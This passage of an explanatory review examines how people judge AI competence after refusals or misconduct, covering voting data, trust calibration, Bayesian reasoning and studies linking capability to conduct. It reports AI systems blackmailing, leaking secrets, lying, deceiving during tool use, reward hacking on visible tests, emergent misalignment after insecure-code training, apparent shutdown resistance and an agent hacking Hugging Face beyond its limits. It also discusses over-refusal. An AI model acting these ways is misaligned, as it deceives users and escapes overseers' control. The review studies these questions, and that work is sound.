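Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the refusal had a good reason. Refusals won 11 per cent of the time when a moderation tool had flagged the request and 7 per cent when it had not. The tool flagged only 30 per cent of the requests that led to ethical refusals. The others included harmless requests about topics such as jokes and cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better.

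These votes are weak evidence about perceived competence because voters don't give reasons for their choices. Someone can vote against a chatbot for refusing to write the joke while believing it is able to write it.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) analyze votes from the same website, by then called LMArena. They estimate that strict refusal policies at the leading companies allow lower-quality open models to compete for risky requests. On those requests, a ranking by votes partly measures which chatbot is willing to answer.

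### What a refusal does to continued use

Newer research examines whether people continue a conversation after a refusal. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does, so simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would be misleading. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random. The same chatbot may, by chance, refuse one user's request and answer an almost identical one from another user. In one case, two users sent Vicuna-13b exactly the same request for a violent gangster speech. The user who was refused left, and the other continued.

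Kireyev applied this idea to logs from 15 chatbot models, some of which appeared in two collections of conversations. The logs contained enough data for a precise estimate for 13 of the 19 combinations of model and collection. A refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these combinations and had no clear effect in the other six. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

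Users of a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely when Kireyev compared similar requests. Most of the apparent effect of refusing came from the kind of request, just as part of the apparent effect of a scandal can come from other events that month.

People who keep using a system may still be dissatisfied with it. In one collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to make users more likely to send another message, by 8 percentage points, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the messages these users sent after a refusal, 78 per cent repeated the refused request or pushed it further.

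Kireyev's method could also measure reactions to misconduct. A chatbot may invent a source for one user and give a real one to another who asks the same question, so researchers could compare how many users in each group continue. They would also need to find out whether users noticed the fake source, and to ask some of them how competent they think the chatbot is. The logs are also limited because they come from research-oriented websites, cover only English, and mostly involve models that companies have since replaced.

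A refusal may affect people's opinion of one answer without affecting their opinion of the whole system. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) than with refusals. But seeing refusals did not significantly change their satisfaction with the chatbot's other answers. People seem to have judged the answers separately rather than shown a horn effect, although satisfaction is not the same as perceived competence. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Ranking chatbots by satisfaction may reward hallucinations, because users may not notice that a confident answer is false.

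### Separating skill from conduct in public evaluations

A public evaluation that combines all requests into one score can rank two equally skilled systems differently. Suppose voters compare chatbots A and B on 90 ordinary requests and 10 harmful ones. Each chatbot wins 45 of the ordinary comparisons. A answers the harmful requests, B refuses them, and voters prefer A every time. A finishes with 55 wins to B's 45 only because it answered the harmful requests.

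Chatbot Arena hides the names of the systems, which should prevent a scandal from influencing votes because voters are not told which company made each system. Pasch's analysis does not test whether this works, since it has no comparison group that saw the names. However, refusals lost votes even though the names were hidden, because voters could still see how each system behaved. Some voters may also recognise a chatbot by its style.

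Researchers have done more testing of separate scales for skill and conduct. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 48.8 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content, but only 20.2 per cent that it can tell right from wrong. In Ullman and Malle's experiment with robots, people also distinguished performance from morality, but evidence about one still affected their ratings of the other.

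Ratings of refusals show the same weakness in separate scales. Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), had 480 people rate chatbots' answers to 3,840 requests on several scales. Direct refusals drew the most negative ratings overall. The chatbot's response style accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its answer, while the user's intentions made almost no difference. Giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People who dislike a refusal may therefore mark it down for ethics as well as for helpfulness, so an evaluator cannot assume that two scales produce independent judgments. Having one group rate skill and another rate conduct would at least stop people from matching their two answers.

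Another safeguard is to have people rate a system's work before they learn about its conduct, so that this knowledge cannot affect their ratings. No experiment on AI systems appears to have compared the two orders, so it is unclear how much difference this makes. For a famous chatbot, the evaluator would also have to hide the name, because many raters would already know about the scandal.

An evaluator could also ask people to rate the system's skill again after revealing its wrongdoing, as Stellar and Willer did with human workers in their first experiment. The change between the two ratings would measure the penalty for wrongdoing, provided that a control group read neutral news and also rated the work twice. Some people may stick to their first rating to seem consistent, so the true penalty could be larger than the measured one.

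In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A chatbot that often refuses on ethical grounds could therefore rank higher when evaluators replace human voters with AI judges, even if its skill hasn't changed.

A conduct score can also mislead if it ignores refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested several automatic measures of bias. One, based on a list of biased words, rated refusals as less biased than real answers because a refusal contains little that could offend. Another flagged every refusal that used "I can't", because the software split off the word "can", which was on its list of hurtful words. Two AI judges, which looked at one answer at a time, flagged few refusals or none. A chatbot that refuses requests about one ethnic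 group more often than another could therefore pass as unbiased. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing a refusal rate for each group beside the scores for skill and conduct.

Publishing separate scores would let readers see that a system predicts loan repayments well but treats applicants unfairly. The unfairness might still affect how they judge its accuracy. The studies of refusals and the Wisconsin survey tested how people rate AI, but did not test how readers use published scores. In the experiment by Stasiuk and colleagues, people knew that a profit-seeking expert had solved the problem and still rated the expert as less competent. An evaluator could test the format before using it by showing some readers only the skill score and others both scores, then asking everyone how accurate they expect the system's next 100 predictions to be.

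## When wrongdoing is evidence of poor performance, and how trust should change

Someone who hears that the loan-screening system discriminates may expect it to make more mistakes. That expectation is sensible if AI systems that treat people unfairly also tend to predict poorly. If a system's conduct is unrelated to its accuracy, the inference is mistaken and may lead people to give up a good tool.

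### Measuring trust calibration

Trust calibration is the match between the trust people have in a system and the trust it deserves. Trust ratings alone cannot measure it, because a rating of 6 out of 7 may or may not be deserved. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people perceive it to be. Researchers compare the two by checking, case by case, whether people follow a system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

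Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that did this. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The most useful cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
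| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Suppose a loan officer and the loan-screening system disagree about 25 old applications with known outcomes. The system is right about 20 of them and the officer about 5. The officer switches to the system's answer in 12 of the 20 and keeps the original answer in 4 of the 5, so 16 final decisions are right. The officer then reads about the discrimination and works through a similar set of 25, switching in only 8 of the 20 and keeping the original answer in all 5. The officer no longer over-relies on the system but gets only 13 final decisions right.

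*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. It would miss the loss, because the fall in the officer's switch fraction from 13 in 25 to 8 in 25 could mean that the officer became wiser or just more suspicious.

People sometimes reject good advice from an AI and sometimes accept bad advice. In a quiz described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice. When they were right to begin with, the AI misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. They also tended to trust explanations because of surface features such as quotations, although an explanation that showed a grasp of the question was a better sign of a correct answer.

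People can also have the right amount of trust by luck. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation treats trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who distrusts an inaccurate chatbot because it is rude has reached the right conclusion, but would also distrust an accurate chatbot that is rude.

### What one violation reveals about accuracy

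Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability after new evidence, shows how much a violation should change an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a system is either strong (95 per cent accurate) or weak (70 per cent accurate), and a user gives it a 0.8 chance of being strong. The user should expect it to be right 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent of the time.

The user then learns that the system has lied to a customer. Suppose weak systems tell such a lie with a probability of 0.20 and strong ones with a probability of 0.10. The chance that a system is strong and lies is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the chance that it is weak and lies is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. Bayes' rule divides the first number by the sum of both:

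P(strong, given the lie) = 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.67

Expected accuracy falls to about 86.7 per cent. With other rates of lying, it can stay the same or rise:

| Chance of lying: weak system | Chance of lying: strong system | Chance it is strong after one lie | Expected accuracy | Matching hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 86.7% | Inept sinner |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 90.0% | Moral decoupling |
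| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 92.2% | Evil genius |

Any of the three reactions can therefore be reasonable. Before calling a lower competence rating a bias, a researcher would need to know how often the rater thinks competent and incompetent systems misbehave.

The rule also explains why the penalty for bad conduct can reasonably exceed the credit for good conduct, as it did for the men in Stellar and Willer's larger student experiment. At the rates in the first row, a system's expected accuracy would rise by only half a point if it had the chance to lie and did not, because most weak systems would have been honest too.

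Direct evidence about the work is usually much stronger. A wrong answer is six times as likely from the weak system as from the strong one (0.30 against 0.05). A single wrong answer would therefore lower expected accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, three times the drop that the lie caused. If the user sees 95 correct answers in 100, that record is about 500 million times as likely from the strong system, and expected accuracy is almost exactly 95 per cent in all three rows of the table.

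A real system can have any level of accuracy, not just one of two. A score of 95 out of 100 fits any true accuracy from about 89 to 98 per cent, so a violation could still shift the estimate a little within that range. The record must also be honest and come from the same kind of work. If the system cheated on the test, the 95 correct answers are much weaker evidence of its accuracy.

### Capability and conduct in current models

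The rates in this example are invented. Research on real models gives different answers for different kinds of misconduct.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found that more capable models tended to behave better. They tested the conduct of 24 models under pressure in 904 scenarios, such as one in which a user claims expert credentials and wants the model to drop a valid criticism. Models that did well on one kind of conduct usually did well on others, so the researchers could summarise each model's conduct in a single score. Among the 19 models rated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, conduct and capability correlated at .72. If both scores follow bell curves, a model that behaves worse than the median has about a 76 per cent chance of also being less capable than the median.

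*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency for blackmail and leaking secrets. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on two tests of academic knowledge were less likely to avoid these acts in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −.44), though they tended to be better at ordinary retail tasks. A correlation of that size gives a badly behaved model only about a 35 per cent chance of being less capable than the median. The correlation shrank to −.16 in an expanded group of 40 models, but the sample was too small to establish whether the two figures really differ.

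Both results could be correct, because the researchers tested different conduct, different abilities and mostly different models. How dishonesty, the violation in the Bayesian example, relates to ability also depends heavily on how it is measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, which the researchers determine by asking separate questions. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, found a weak tendency for more accurate models to be more honest, although GPT-5 was both the most accurate and the least honest.

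More capable models are also better at resisting some kinds of pressure, but not others. Across the nine models in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), more capable models gave in less often to misleading pressure on factual questions (a correlation of −.78), but capability had almost no correlation with giving in on moral questions (+.03). In *DecepEval* (2026), stronger models were generally less deceptive when using tools, but slightly more deceptive when writing code in situations meant to tempt them.

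A model can also understand morality better without behaving better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a tenfold increase in size brings models' answers to moral dilemmas about 21 per cent closer to people's. But in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tested newer models on human rights problems, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on safety.

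The ratio of misconduct between weak and strong models varies across these results. A model that abandons a correct fact under pressure is probably one of the weaker ones. A lie or a moral lapse is much poorer evidence of weakness, and for many such violations a user would do better to assume that weak and strong models commit them equally often.

### Safety training as the cause

Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to be better aligned, but they attribute this mainly to expensive safety training. People who infer good morals from intelligence may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason, and they would misjudge a capable model that had not had such training. Inferring low skill from bad conduct is unreliable for the same reason, since a badly behaved model may come from a company that spent little on safety.

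Differences between companies support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on who made them. Within a single company's models, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged only −.14. In Petrova and Burden's results, Mistral Large 3 behaved slightly worse than the smaller Mistral Small 3.2. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses far more than general gains in capability would predict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) warns that training for other purposes may weaken a model's safety unless developers make safety an explicit goal.

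Experiments that retrain the same model are better evidence of cause. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice, but not on good advice in the same fields. Further training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misconduct caused by insecure code.

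In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training that causes misconduct also makes models less skilled. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misconduct, then tested the models' science knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions, and measured how often their answers made sense. In the table, misconduct runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), and the other columns are changes in percentage points.

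| Model | Increase in misconduct | Change in capability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

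Four of the eight models behaved clearly worse after the extra training, while their capability scores changed by less than 2 points. Across all eight, models whose misconduct increased more also tended to lose more capability (a correlation of about −.66), but without Ministral the correlation is only about −.24. The drop in coherent answers is better evidence that bad conduct and poor work can occur together. However, each model was compared with itself before the extra training, so the training could have caused some of the drop regardless of its moral content.

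### Violations that share a cause with errors

A violation is a good reason to expect mistakes when the same fault produces both. Suppose the bank trained its system on the decisions of past loan officers who unfairly rejected applicants from one ethnic group. The system would learn to underestimate how likely members of that group are to repay, which is both unjust and inaccurate. The 90 per cent test result might not reveal the error, because the test used old loans with known outcomes, and nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The reader who expects the system to make more mistakes would then have good reason to, at least about that group.

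If the bank had instead told an accurate system to reject the group, the discrimination would not be evidence of how well the system predicts. Likewise, a chatbot that secretly sells a user's messages to advertisers may still plan holidays well.

In emergent misalignment, wrongdoing and poor performance share a narrow cause. Training a model on insecure code makes it write bad code and also behave badly elsewhere. If a coding assistant suddenly starts insulting people, a programmer would be right to check its code but would have less reason to doubt its arithmetic.

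The clearest evidence linking cheating to weak skill comes from programming tests. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure, for instance by writing code that handles only the cases the test checks. *SpecBench* (2026) measured it by comparing models' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden ones. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, and even the strongest models scored somewhat lower there. A record of good scores would normally outweigh a violation in judging competence, but this kind of cheating makes the scores unreliable, so a user who catches a model doing it should disregard its visible scores and test it again.

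Apparent wrongdoing may also be confusion. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue that many studies reporting AI misconduct have not ruled out other explanations. They cite research in which models' apparent resistance to shutdown was closely linked to confusion. Confusion is a competence problem, so observers are right to lower their opinion of a confused model's skill, even if they are wrong about its motives.

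Some violations are instead evidence of competence, because they are hard to commit. OpenAI's agents needed skill to hack Hugging Face, and a model that lies has an answer it believes but chooses to give another.

### When performance ratings follow danger

People could apply all this correctly only if their ratings of performance reflected actual performance, and an experiment on train safety suggests that they often don't. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people sequences of ten images with pedestrians near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

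Participants gave the AI an average score of 95.0 when it found everyone. The score fell to 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see or identify, and to 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. The number of mistakes doesn't explain this difference. When the AI missed someone in exactly three of the ten images, for example, participants gave it 65.6 if the person was hard to see and 45.3 if the person was obvious.

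This extra penalty could be sensible, since a good detector should rarely miss an obvious person. But the obvious misses also tended to involve people closer to the train, who were in more danger. They often came after the AI had already detected the person, while the less obvious misses came early in a sequence, when the person was still far away. Müller could not separate the effects of obviousness, danger and earlier detection.

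The effect of danger is harder to defend as a judgment of accuracy. When the AI missed a person who was hard to see, participants rated it 36.3 if the person was on the tracks right in front of the train and 81.9 if the person was far away and off the tracks. Participants had learned from an instruction video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess risk. Müller suggests that they rated it on the wider job of avoiding collisions. Whether the AI missed someone in three images or in all ten made no reliable difference to their ratings.

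The AI in this experiment made mistakes but did nothing immoral. If the potential harm of a mistake can lower a performance rating by 45 points, some of the drop in ratings after a real scandal may also come from harm rather than wrongdoing. Researchers could separate the two by comparing a harmful violation with an equally harmful accident. The participants were laypeople, and professional safety inspectors might judge accuracy more independently of danger.

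### The costs of too much and too little trust

Schlicker and colleagues note that people who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may stop checking its work, while people who underestimate it may ignore correct results. How much harm these errors do depends on what would replace the system. Suppose the bank could use a human loan officer who is right 88 per cent of the time. If weak systems lie twice as often as strong ones, a lie lowers the system's expected accuracy to 86.7 per cent, and switching to the officer prevents about 13 mistakes in every 1,000 applications. If both kinds lie equally often, switching adds 20 mistakes. If the system also has a long record of 95 per cent accuracy, switching adds 70.

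Relying on a polite but weak system can do far more harm. A bank that picks a polite system with 70 per cent accuracy over a rude one with 95 per cent gets 250 more decisions wrong in every 1,000. A system can even behave well because it lacks ability. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, scores a failed attempt as safe. The safest of 18 models on that test was Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked among the lowest in knowledge. Some of its apparent safety may come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them, and a more skilled version with the same tendencies would be more dangerous.

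The third error is assuming that a system that behaves badly must be incompetent. A company that dismisses a deceitful agent as a clumsy tool may test it behind weak security or leave it unsupervised. The Hugging Face hack showed that an agent that ignores its limits can be skilled enough to do serious damage. The inept sinner inference does the most harm here, because it leads people to take too few precautions with capable systems that misbehave.

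### Refusing a skilled wrongdoer

Someone can reasonably refuse to use an AI system that behaves badly without doubting its skill. Schlicker and colleagues draw on a widely used model of trust between people in which ability, benevolence and integrity are separate grounds for trust. A capable system can therefore lose a user's trust by failing on integrity. Greater skill can also make dishonesty more harmful, since a dishonest financial adviser who understands tax law can steal more than one who does not.

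Bayes' rule supports this too. Suppose all systems are 90 per cent accurate, but half of them mistreat one customer in 1,000 and the other half mistreat one in 10. If a user sees a system mistreat a customer, that system almost certainly belongs to the worse half, and the chance that it will mistreat the next customer rises from about 5 to about 10 per cent. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent. The user should therefore lower their moral trust in the system and leave their performance trust unchanged.

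Other reasons to refuse to use an AI system don't depend on how well it predicts. If a bank's system rejects an applicant because of their ethnicity, that is unjust, however well the system predicts repayment for everyone else. A customer may also not want to give money to a company that profits from such a system.

The usual measures of trust calibration would count these refusals as mistakes. A loan officer who ignores the system's correct advice on principle would be scored as under-relying on it, just like one who wrongly thinks it is inaccurate. Researchers can tell the two apart by also asking how many of the next 100 predictions the officer expects the system to get right. If the system is about 90% accurate, an officer who answers 90 and still won't use it has judged its accuracy correctly.

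A bank that refuses on principle to keep using a biased system can leave applicants worse off if the human officer who takes over is just as biased and makes more mistakes. The bank might do better to keep using the system's predictions, correct the unfair ones, and have someone review every rejection. That would be harder to justify if the system deceived its supervisors, because they could not be sure what they were reviewing.
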